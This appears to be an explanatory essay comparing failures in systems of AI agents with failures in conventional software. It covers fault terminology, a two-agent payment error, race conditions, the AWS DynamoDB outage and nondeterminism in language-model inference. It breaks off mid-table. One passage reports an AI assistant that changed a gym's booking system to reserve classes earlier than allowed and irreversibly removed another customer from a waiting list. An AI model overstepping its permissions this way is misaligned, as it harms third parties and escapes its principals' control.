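# Emergent and Cascading Failures in Systems of AI Agents, Compared with Failures in Conventional Software

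## What agents are and how engineers describe failure

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, that other software runs in a loop. The loop lets the model carry out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, sending messages or paying bills. Some organisations run several agents together. People often claim that such systems fail differently from conventional software. On this view, conventional software fails deterministically, meaning that the same input produces the same wrong result every time, and locally, meaning that the damage stays in the part that broke. Agents are said to fail in cascades, where one component's failure causes the next, and in emergent ways, where the trouble comes from how the parts interact.

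Recent papers on security, software testing and reliability engineering describe different ways in which agents depart from conventional software. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day meeting in Valencia in March 2026, where thirty experts from universities, industry and government listed the security and privacy problems that agents raise. It says that the field's basic concepts, including certification, developed around "bounded, deterministic, attributable systems", and that agents violate the assumptions behind them. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out that conventional tests assume that a function returns the same output for the same input and that a test either passes or fails, whereas an agent may pass a test once by luck. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) adds that agents can jointly produce a bad outcome "even when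 each individual agent behaves as intended".

Most of this is expert judgement, and some of it weakens the contrast between agent systems and conventional software. Xing and Lin begin their discussion of cascades with power grids and networks of connected devices, where engineers have studied cascading failures extensively and where such failures don't require a language model.

A certifier who tests a product only once assumes that it will behave in use as it did in the test. Jenkins and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for AI agents, because a developer may update an agent or connect it to new tools after the assessment, and because an agent may behave differently among other agents than it does alone. They call for continuous auditing but concede that the techniques for doing it at scale are still at an early stage.

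*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to agents is "silent coverage" within existing cyber and liability policies, whose premiums do not reflect it. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could lead many policyholders to claim at once. Several of the paper's authors work in insurance and have cover to sell, which is a reason to discount their urgency a little, but not their point about concentration. Other insurers are increasingly excluding AI from general and professional liability policies, as Lucas reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026).

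Government cybersecurity agencies disagree with the Valencia group about how new the problem is. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It describes a cascade that arises "not from a single bug" but from the structure of the system. Even so, it recommends handling agents within existing security frameworks, because they are still IT systems. Jenkins and colleagues, by contrast, want the concepts rebuilt.

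### The loop and its parts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the loop as three repeated steps: planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, and observing the outcome. The paper adds that words like "plan" describe a pattern in the model's output and do not imply human-like thought.

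The model only turns text into text. Ordinary software called the harness does everything else. The harness sends the model instructions, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model's output names a tool and the values to give it, for example a mailbox search for unpaid invoices. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending.

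Tools are functions that connect an agent to systems outside the model, such as databases, web search, payment interfaces, and sometimes other agents. Memory is information that the harness stores and later gives back to the model, within one task or across many.

Most of an agent is conventional software, and conventional faults can start its failures, including cascades inside a single agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical sequence: a tool returns an error, the agent reasons badly while trying to recover, and the bad reasoning escalates into an endless loop.

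People give an agent a goal without the steps, one of what the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call "underspecified objectives". The model itself fills in the steps, and it may do so differently each time. The agent then uses tools to carry them out, which can have lasting effects. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls a chatbot's mistakes informational and an agent's mistakes operational. A user can notice a chatbot's mistake and discard the answer, but once an agent has committed a payment, the consequences may persist whatever it does next.

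### How agents connect

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what another does or knows. Reid and colleagues count any channel as a link, whether a direct message, a structured call from one program to another, or a file that both agents can read and write. The pattern of links is the system's topology. Four basic topologies recur, and simple arithmetic on a group of ten agents shows how they differ.

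| Topology | Who receives whose output | Links among ten agents | Most handoffs between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its output to the next | 9 | 9 |
| Star | A hub hands out tasks to nine workers and collects the results | 9 | 2, through the hub |
| Mesh | Every agent can message every other | 45 | 1 |
| Independent workers | Ten agents work separately and a final step merges their outputs | None | No route exists |

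A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so doubling the group from ten agents to twenty raises the number of links from 45 to 190. In a one-way chain of ten, an agent's mistake can reach only the agents after it, so a mistake by the first agent can reach all nine others. Independent workers cannot pass mistakes to one another, but any worker's mistake can reach the step that merges their results.

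The businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents deliberately. The main exception was coding tools, in which a hub starts worker agents for parts of a job. Some customer-service systems also passed a query along a short chain of agents, often with only one active at a time. But agents working for different employees could also interact through shared documents, calendars and code, creating connections within an organisation that nobody planned.

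### Fault, error and failure

A joint committee of computing societies began work on a vocabulary for failure in 1980, long before engineers had agents. The version in common use dates from 2004. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error, such as a programmer's mistake or a burst of radiation.

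A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Many errors never become failures, because a later calculation overwrites the wrong value or a redundant component masks it. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, labels the steps of the sequence:

fault → *activation* → error → *propagation* → failure → *causation* → next fault

The last arrow links one component to the next. When one component supplies another and its output goes wrong, that failure becomes an external fault for the second component. The second component need not contain a bug in the everyday sense, but it must have what Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability, an internal weakness, such as a missing check, that lets the external fault do harm.

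These definitions are meant to cover everything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with human operators. The standard account of conventional failure in 2004 therefore included spread from component to component, which makes the word "locally" in the claim look doubtful.

### One wrong payment, twice

A company in Germany keeps its accounts in euros, and a supplier in Toronto sends it an invoice for 10,000 Canadian dollars. At hypothetical round rates, a Canadian dollar is worth 0.60 euros and a US dollar 0.90, so the company owes 6,000 euros.

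An ordinary payment program looks up the exchange rate by currency code, and its specification requires the rate for the invoice's currency. Months ago, a programmer typed the US rate into the Canadian row of the table. This wrong entry is the fault, and it stays dormant until the Toronto invoice activates it. The program then holds 9,000 euros as the sum due, which is the error. The failure occurs when the program sends the bank an order for that amount. The bank's software executes the order because it is well-formed and comes from a genuine customer, and the wrong figure enters the ledger and the cash forecast. An accountant who spots the discrepancy can compare the program's output with the specification, trace the discrepancy to the table and correct one row.

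Now suppose two agents share the job. One reads the invoices and writes a short summary of each, with the amount in euros. The other pays the amounts in the summaries. This time the invoice shows "$10,000" above the Toronto address. The first agent reads the dollar sign as US dollars and writes that 9,000 euros are due, and the second agent pays that amount.

In terms of the same chain, the wrong figure in the first agent's record is an error and the summary is that agent's failure. The summary is also an external fault for the second agent, which is vulnerable to it because it never sees the invoice. The second agent trusts the first in the sense used by Avižienis and colleagues, who say that one system trusts another to the extent that it has no means of tolerating the other's failures. They allow that such trust may be "unthinking".

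Finding the original fault is harder. It could be the model's reading of the sign, the supplier's careless invoice, the instruction, which didn't cover currencies, or the design that let one agent pay based on what another wrote. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* includes a similar scenario, in which several agents jointly approve a payment and investigators struggle to identify which component or design choice caused the mistake. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sorts AI failures into four levels: a single technical component, the operating loop, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and its governance. A severe incident may span all four.

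It is also hard to say which written requirement the agents broke. The first produced a summary with an amount in euros, and the second paid the amount listed. Nobody had written a requirement to ask about a bare dollar sign on a Toronto invoice, because a human clerk would probably have asked without being told.

The outcome still counts as a failure because Avižienis and colleagues judge a system against its function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than its written specification. A service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to users. The fault then lies in the specification, and people may recognise the failure only by its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues accept that such failures can be "subjective and disputable". Conventional software also fails this way, but agents are more exposed because companies often give them jobs so that nobody has to write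 out every step.

A natural response is to write out more of the steps. Reid and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a travel-booking example. A chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text request that omits the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. When the chatbot sends a form instead, the booking agent can see the empty fields and stops to ask. A currency field would help the payment agents in the same way if the first agent left it blank, but not if it entered "USD", because the form would then be complete but wrong.

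An incident from August 2026 shows that real cases can be hard to classify as success or failure. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym permitted. Judged only by the user's request, the assistant succeeded, but it also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

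### Four questions inside one claim

A system is safe if it does not cause serious harm when nobody is attacking it, and secure if an attacker cannot cause harm by breaking or misusing it. Avižienis and colleagues treat an attack as a malicious external fault, so the same chain describes both kinds of failure. If a fraudster had printed the ambiguous dollar sign on purpose, the wrong payment would be a security failure, but every later step would be the same. The distinction still matters for insurance. Cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), and a policy built on that definition is hard to apply to a loss that an agent causes without an intruder.

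The contrast between "deterministic and local" failures and "emergent and cascading" ones combines distinctions that can vary independently.

The payment program will repeat its error, overpaying every Canadian invoice by half until someone corrects the table. The agent might read the next dollar sign correctly, since its output can vary between runs.

Does it spread? In both versions it does. The wrong figure reaches the bank whether a program or an agent produced it.

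The mistake doesn't really arise from interaction, even with two agents, because anyone who checked the first agent's summary against the invoice would have found it there. The Gradient Institute warned of a harder case in 2025, writing that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

Components can fail together because they share a cause. Suppose the company adds a third agent to check each summary against the invoice. If it runs on the same model as the first agent, both may misread the same sign, and the check will pass even though no error has spread from one to the other. The usual form of the claim leaves out this possibility, which could cost insurers the most because three providers are behind most deployments.

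## Deterministic failure in conventional software, and its exceptions

The usual contrast between conventional software and AI agents holds for the payment program with the wrong exchange rate. An engineer can rerun the Toronto invoice and get 9,000 euros every time while tracing the error to its row of the table. After correcting the row, the engineer reruns the invoice, gets the correct 6,000 euros, and keeps the invoice as a permanent test in case the error returns.

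This routine rests on a chain of premises:

1. A program that receives the same input in the same starting state gives the same output.
2. An engineer can therefore reproduce a failure by supplying the input that caused it.
3. By repeating the failure under observation, the engineer can trace it to a defect in the code.
4. The engineer can then correct the defect, replay the input and confirm that the failure has gone.

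The chain holds for much software, including some that runs on thousands of machines. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied a random sample of 198 severe failures in five widely used distributed systems, meaning programs whose parts run on several computers and exchange messages. In 147 of them (74%), the right sequence of inputs would always reproduce the failure. Engineers could reproduce 77% of the failures with a unit test, a short automated check of one part of a program, and almost none needed more than three machines to reproduce. Finding the right sequence could still be hard, because most failures required two or more events, such as starting a service and then writing a file, usually in a particular order.

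That leaves a quarter of the failures in which the right inputs were not enough.

### What counts as the same input

Whether a program is deterministic depends on what one counts as its input and output. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, stresses that determinism is a property of models, the descriptions engineers reason with, and not of physical systems. Edwards, in *On Determinism*, similarly defines a system as deterministic if the outputs its description covers depend only on the design and on the inputs the description covers. For example, the gates of a logic circuit may switch faster or slower as the supply voltage fluctuates, but the circuit is still deterministic if it settles on the same answer.

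Programs in the language C show how easily a relevant factor can be left out of the description. Edwards describes a function call that sets one variable to 1 in its first argument and to 2 in its second. The C standard does not specify which assignment happens first, so the variable may end up as either, depending on the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions. Edwards's compiler warned about this mistake when the assignments were written directly in the call, but not when they were inside separate functions. Similarly, a program that reads the clock is deterministic only if its inputs include the current time and the precise details of how fast it runs, which people rarely record.

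Speed matters most when two processes (running programs) share data. Suppose the German company runs two copies of its payment program, A and B, which update the same running total of the day's payments. The total is 20,000 euros when A pays 6,000 and B pays 1,000, so it should become 27,000. Each copy reads the total, adds its own payment and writes the result back. Because each copy must read before it writes, the two reads and two writes can happen in six different orders.

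| Order of steps | Final total (euros) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 27,000 | Correct |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 27,000 | Correct |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 21,000 | A's payment is missing |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 21,000 | A's payment is missing |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 26,000 | B's payment is missing |
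| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 26,000 | B's payment is missing |

In the failing orderings, both copies read 20,000 before either writes, and the later write erases the earlier one. Engineers call this a race condition, which means the result depends on the relative timing of steps whose order is not enforced.

The six orderings are far from equally likely. If each copy takes a millisecond between reading and writing, and both start at random moments within the same second, they overlap about once in 500 runs, so a single test will almost certainly pass. Each copy is deterministic, and so is the pair if the ordering counts as an input. But the ordering depends on the operating system's scheduling and whatever else the machine is doing, and the invoices don't record it. An engineer who replays the same two invoices will therefore usually get the correct total.

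A lock fixes the fault by making each copy's read and write atomic, meaning that no other process can act on the total between them. Only the two correct orderings remain possible, but one copy must sometimes wait for the other.

### Bugs that vanish on retry

The best-known early evidence on failures that do not recur comes from Tandem Computers, which made machines designed to keep working when a part broke. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) analysed 166 failures that customers reported from more than 2,000 systems over seven months, and estimated that about as many went unreported. After excluding early problems with new products and some disc failures, Gray attributed 42% of the remaining 107 failures to system administration, such as a wrong command during maintenance, and 25% to software. Hardware contributed little because a spare usually took over.

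Tandem supplied about 4 million lines of code, and Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived testing. Those several thousand bugs should have caused more outages than they did. Gray's explanation was that testing and months of use remove most of the bugs that cause a failure every time, and that the remaining bugs depend on rare circumstances, such as a temporary device fault, a full disc or a race condition. Engineers call the first kind Bohrbugs because they are solid, like Niels Bohr's model of the atom. The second kind are called Heisenbugs, after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because they tend to go away when someone looks at them.

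Gray tested the idea on the spooler, a program that queues jobs for printing, using error logs from several dozen systems. The spooler's processes stopped when they detected a fault, and a partner process then retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug, which happened in one case out of 132.

However, the retry did not repeat the same input in the same state. A different process took over a moment later, and Gray explains that retries work because the environment has changed slightly. The experiment therefore shows that most faults in the spooler's logs disappeared when conditions changed a little, but it does not show that the program was nondeterministic. A small difference between the two attempts helps recovery. Gray notes that pairs of processors executing the same instructions in lockstep give no protection against Heisenbugs, because both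 fail in exactly the same way.

Yuan and colleagues found that only 26% of failures were nondeterministic, a much smaller share than Gray found. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Gray counted every fault in a log, including those that a retry fixed before any user noticed. Yuan and colleagues counted distinct problems that users had reported and developers had confirmed, and a failure that cannot be repeated is harder for users to report and for developers to confirm. Neither figure gives the share for software in general.

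Heisenbugs also make it harder to locate a failure after reproducing it. Of the 51 nondeterministic failures in the later study, 27 depended on when an outside event arrived relative to some step inside the system. A tester can at least control the outside event. Most of the others arose from threads, which are parts of one program that run at the same time and share memory. Adding a single line of logging code can change the timing enough to hide such a failure. Yuan and colleagues had to insert delays into the code to reproduce some of them.

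Engineers do not always try to remove these bugs. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, use the name Mandelbugs for faults that appear to behave chaotically, and point out that a simple retry may be enough to cope with them. Gray cites a Tandem study in which a high percentage of outages came from bugs that already had fixes, but the failing systems had not yet installed them. Customers had reason to delay installing these fixes, because maintenance caused about a third of the outages in Gray's reduced sample.

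### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a race condition disrupted a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other companies. As with the two payment programs, one process acted on information that another had already made out of date. The fault affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automated system that updated DynamoDB's DNS records in Northern Virginia.

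That system had two kinds of component. A Planner watched the health and capacity of the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic, and periodically wrote a new plan for distributing the traffic among them. Enactors put the plans into effect. Three Enactors worked independently in separate zones, so that the loss of one would not stop the updates. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in force. The conflict developed as follows:

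1. Enactor 1 made its check and started work, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor 2 took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. Enactor 2 began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. Enactor 1 reached DynamoDB's main regional entry and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had passed long before and was now out of date.
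6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and every address for the entry disappeared.

If Enactor 1 had reached the entry before Enactor 2, the newer plan would have replaced the older one. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked all the Enactors from applying later plans, so people had to repair it by hand. The redundancy that protected the system against the loss of one Enactor also allowed two of them to conflict.

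The entry went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the directory by 2:25 a.m. Other services took much longer to recover.

| Service | How the fault reached it | Full recovery | Time since 11:48 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB (database) | Its regional directory entry lost all addresses | 2:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min |
| EC2 (rented servers) | The system that manages physical servers needed DynamoDB for its regular checks | 1:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min |
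| Network Load Balancer (spreads traffic over servers) | New servers went into use before their network settings arrived, so health checks failed | 2:09 p.m. | 14 h 21 min |
| Lambda (runs customers' code on demand) | It relied on DynamoDB, and later lost capacity through the load balancers' health checks | 2:15 p.m. | 14 h 27 min |
| Redshift (data analysis) | It could not replace some of its servers while EC2 was failing to launch new ones | 4:05 a.m. the next day | 28 h 17 min |

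EC2 still had problems after the DynamoDB fault was fixed. Its management system holds a lease on each physical server and confirms it with a check every few minutes. During the outage the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, so many servers needed new leases at once that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added more work to the queue. Researchers call an overload that continues after its trigger is gone a metastable failure. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which cleared the queues. By then a backlog of network settings had built up, and the delayed settings caused the failed health checks in the load balancers.

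Servers that customers had started before the outage kept running, but problems also spread beyond Northern Virginia. Because of a separate defect, Redshift looked up users' groups in Northern Virginia wherever the customer was, so for about an hour and a half customers in every AWS region lost one way of logging in to run queries. The messaging service Signal was also down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*.

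One of the smaller failures closely resembles the case of the two payment agents. AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond successfully. The bypass did not cover invalid answers, so when the system returned them during the outage, the site locked out legitimate customers.

### Finding and repairing a race

Replaying the same plans would rarely have reproduced the AWS failure, because it also depended on the unlucky delays. AWS's engineers still located the defect precisely, and outsiders were soon able to study it.

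Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, used AWS's published account to build a small model of the system, with one Planner and two Enactors. A model checker is a program that tries every possible ordering of a model's steps and tests whether a stated rule always holds. The checker found an ordering that breaks one of Younas's rules, that no Enactor may delete the active plan. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and begins its clean-up, deleting plans 1 and 2 but not plan 3, which is not yet old enough. The slower Enactor then applies plan 3. The faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3 while it is active. Younas fixed the model by making the critical steps atomic.

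*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) presents a second model, whose result depended on how finely it divided the Enactors' work. Its first version treated everything an Enactor does with a plan as one atomic step, so no race could appear. Splitting the work into receiving, applying and cleaning up exposed the race. An engineer whose model was too coarse could have declared the faulty design safe. The design separates these steps so that Enactors can work in parallel instead of waiting for one another's slow steps.

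AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. Many of the other changes it announced address how the failure spread, including a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove and tests for recovering leases.

Some failures are much harder to repair. Hackett and Kuppe (2023) describe a 28-day incident in Microsoft's Azure cloud service that engineers could not practically reproduce at small scale. Microsoft contained it by withdrawing a feature, because a full repair would have required a costly, multi-year redesign.

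### Four properties that come apart

The word "deterministic" often stands in for several different virtues.

| Property | Meaning | Software that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The same input and starting state always give the same output | The two payment programs, if the order of their steps does not count as input |
| Reproducible | An engineer can make the failure happen again on demand | A deterministic program that failed on an input nobody recorded |
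| Predictable | Someone can say beforehand what the system will do | A program that follows a chaotic rule from a starting value known only roughly |
| Specified | Someone has laid down what the system ought to do | A payment program with no rule for an invoice in two currencies |

An engineer can reproduce a race condition that occurs once in 500 runs by automating 5,000 runs, which should trigger it about ten times. Engineers can also predict that a million pairs of payments will lose about 2,000 entries, but not which entries.

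A deterministic process can still be hard to predict. One example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 whenever the result is 1 or more. The same starting number always produces the same sequence, but two starting numbers that differ by a thousandth soon produce very different values.

| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
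| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.264 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.056 |

Each step doubles the gap, so someone who knows the start to within a billionth can forecast fewer than thirty steps, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* distinguishes determinism, which concerns how nature behaves, from predictability, which concerns what people can observe, analyse and compute.

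Ordinary computers can be hard to forecast too. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) treat computers as deterministic systems and try to forecast how heavily programs will load the processor and memory. The load is easy to predict for some simple programs, but not for more complex ones such as the compiler gcc. They conjecture that complexity can overwhelm the forecasting methods. A wrong forecast does no harm to a program that works alone, but when processes race, the load affects which one arrives first.

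### Which differences from agents survive

Conventional software is deterministic only if its inputs include everything that affects its output, including the order in which messages arrive and steps run. Large distributed systems seldom control or record all of these inputs. The software behind AWS can therefore behave differently from one run to the next, as AI agents can, although language models also have sources of variation that conventional software lacks.

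The two kinds of failure differ more sharply in what engineers can do after noticing them. Younas's checker could work through every ordering in a small imitation of the AWS system because the components had only a few possible steps, but nobody can list everything a language model might write after reading a Toronto invoice. A race also arises from particular steps in the code, which engineers can rewrite. The misread dollar sign comes from billions of numbers that the model acquired in training, and engineers have no routine way to find and edit the ones responsible. They can reword the instruction or add a check, but they must then test whether the change helped and what else it altered.

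Making the agent deterministic would not solve this, because an agent that reads the sign as US dollars on every run still pays the wrong amount.

The difference in specification may matter most. The rule "Never delete the active plan" fits on one line, and a program can test it. Gray's retries relied on such rules, because a Tandem process stopped only when a check on its own data failed. A summary that gives the amount as 9,000 euros breaks no rule written for the payment agents, so nothing triggers a retry and the second agent pays. The AWS support site had a similar weakness, but its engineers could establish afterwards what a valid answer would have been. When an amount has only a dollar sign, the company may have to ask the supplier which currency it meant.

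## Why an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next

If the company ran its first payment agent on the Toronto invoice again, the agent might read the bare dollar sign correctly. Several things can differ between runs, and eliminating one of these differences does not eliminate the rest.

| What varies | How it could change the payment | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | The model writes "US" on one run and "Canadian" on another | Always taking the likeliest word |
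| Rounding in the model's arithmetic | Two almost equally likely words swap places | Doing every sum in a fixed order |
| The agent's surroundings | A website with exchange rates is down, or has a new layout | Recording the tools' results and playing them back |
| The reading of the instruction | Nobody has told the agent what a bare dollar sign means, so either reading is reasonable | A written rule, or a question to the supplier |
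| The plan | One run starts with the supplier's address, another with the exchange rate | Giving the agent a fixed plan |

### Random choices between words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it randomly picks one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

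Suppose the model gives an 80% probability to reading the sign as Canadian dollars, which is correct. If the software picks a reading at random according to the model's probabilities, the agent misreads the invoice on about one run in five. At temperature 0, it reads the invoice correctly every time. But if the correct reading has a probability of only 40%, the agent is wrong every time at temperature 0, while random selection would make it right on about two runs in five.

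### Rounding errors and other people's requests

Models often give varying answers even at temperature 0, because of how computers add. A computer stores most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of significant digits. It therefore has to round the results of many additions, and the order of the additions can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

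0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small compared with 10²⁰ that rounding removes it before the subtraction. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The company also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Producing a single token takes billions of additions, many of them done in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, a thousand times on a graphics processor, and every result was identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel parts of the processor finishing in an unpredictable order.

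The company traced the variation to batching. To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the processor divides up each sum. With a small batch, some of the processor's cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits one long sum among several cores and then adds their subtotals. With a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself. The two methods add the numbers in different orders, so the totals may differ in their last digits.

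A server that receives exactly the same batch of requests twice gives the same outputs both times. Like the software behind AWS, it is deterministic if you count everything it is handling at the time as its input. But a user can't see or control the other users' requests in the batch, so the output seems to them to vary at random.

A difference in the last digits usually changes nothing, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but the model bases each new token on all the text so far, so one different word can change the rest of the answer.

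The effect also occurs on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only how busy a server was, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

### Fixing the order of addition

A server can prevent this variation by adding up each request's numbers in an order that does not depend on the rest of the batch, a method called batch-invariant computation. With this method, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman. The fixed order is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds on standard software and 42 seconds with the batch-invariant method after some tuning.

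*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how the technique went from that article into production software in less than a year. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that companies use to serve models, now offer it as an option. In November 2026, vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labelled the feature as beta and warned that it may slow the server down.

Estimates of the slowdown differ widely. *LLM-42*, a paper from January 2026, describes a server that was generating text for ten requests when an eleventh arrived that needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to switch to the slower method, and total output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) puts the loss at up to 74%. *LLM-42* suggests that such losses are why companies mostly confine deterministic inference to debugging and verification.

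Deterministic inference may be getting faster. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took roughly 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the standard modes, while their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent uses the same fast methods of computation but chooses among them in advance, based on the traffic the operator expects. If the actual traffic differs, Detent can take about four times as long as it would with the right settings. These figures come from the designers' own tests.

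The deterministic modes do not yet work for every model. Qin and colleagues varied how the server handled the same prompts and compared the model's raw scores for the next token, bit by bit. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, the scores from Meta's Llama 3.1 matched in every comparison, but the scores from Google's Gemma 3 matched in none of the 90 comparisons in which the server divided a prompt into pieces of different sizes. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and a mismatch in the scores does not necessarily change the model's output.

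### Counting successes in a row

An agent's average success rate does not measure how much its results vary from run to run. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. A more optimistic metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
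| Pattern | Succeeds on every task 90% of the time | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the other 10% |
| Average success on one run | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs (pass@8) | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Success on all eight runs (pass^8) | 43%, which is 0.9⁸ | 90% |

Running agent A again usually helps, if someone can tell a good result from a bad one. Running agent B again wastes money, but the company can use testing to find the tasks this agent fails and give them to people instead.

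To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, or C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds on eight of ten runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 62%.

Real agents fall between A and B. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 500 tasks that involved repairing faults in real software. Each model attempted every task ten times with each combination of two harnesses and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table compares the results for two of the models with those expected under each pattern, given the same average.

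| Model | Average success | Success on all five runs | If every task were equally likely to succeed | If the same tasks always succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% | 63.5% |

Both models are much more consistent than they would be if every task were equally hard and each run's outcome were independent. Differences between tasks therefore explain most of the difference between success and failure. But chance still matters enough that DeepSWE-preview solved fewer than half as many tasks five times in a row as it solved on an average run.

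Chance also makes it harder to compare agents. An unchanged agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the benchmark, so a gain of two or three points in a single run may be due to chance alone.

A measured pass^k also goes out of date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, points out that an agent's risks shift when someone updates its model, adds a tool or changes its credentials, or when its environment changes. The draft proposes tying any reliability claim to one exact configuration, with an expiry date and a list of changes that would void the claim.

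### Testing the causes separately

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) investigates which sources of variation matter most. It tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks involving a computer's desktop, browser and office programs. One agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

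The researchers changed one factor at a time and measured pass^3. In the table, "Claude" means Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and "Kimi" means Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5.

| What the researchers changed | pass^3 before and after |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0 and batch-invariant computation | Qwen3-VL 22.2% → 16.6%; OpenCUA 12.5% → 18.0%; UI-TARS 15.2% → 20.5% |
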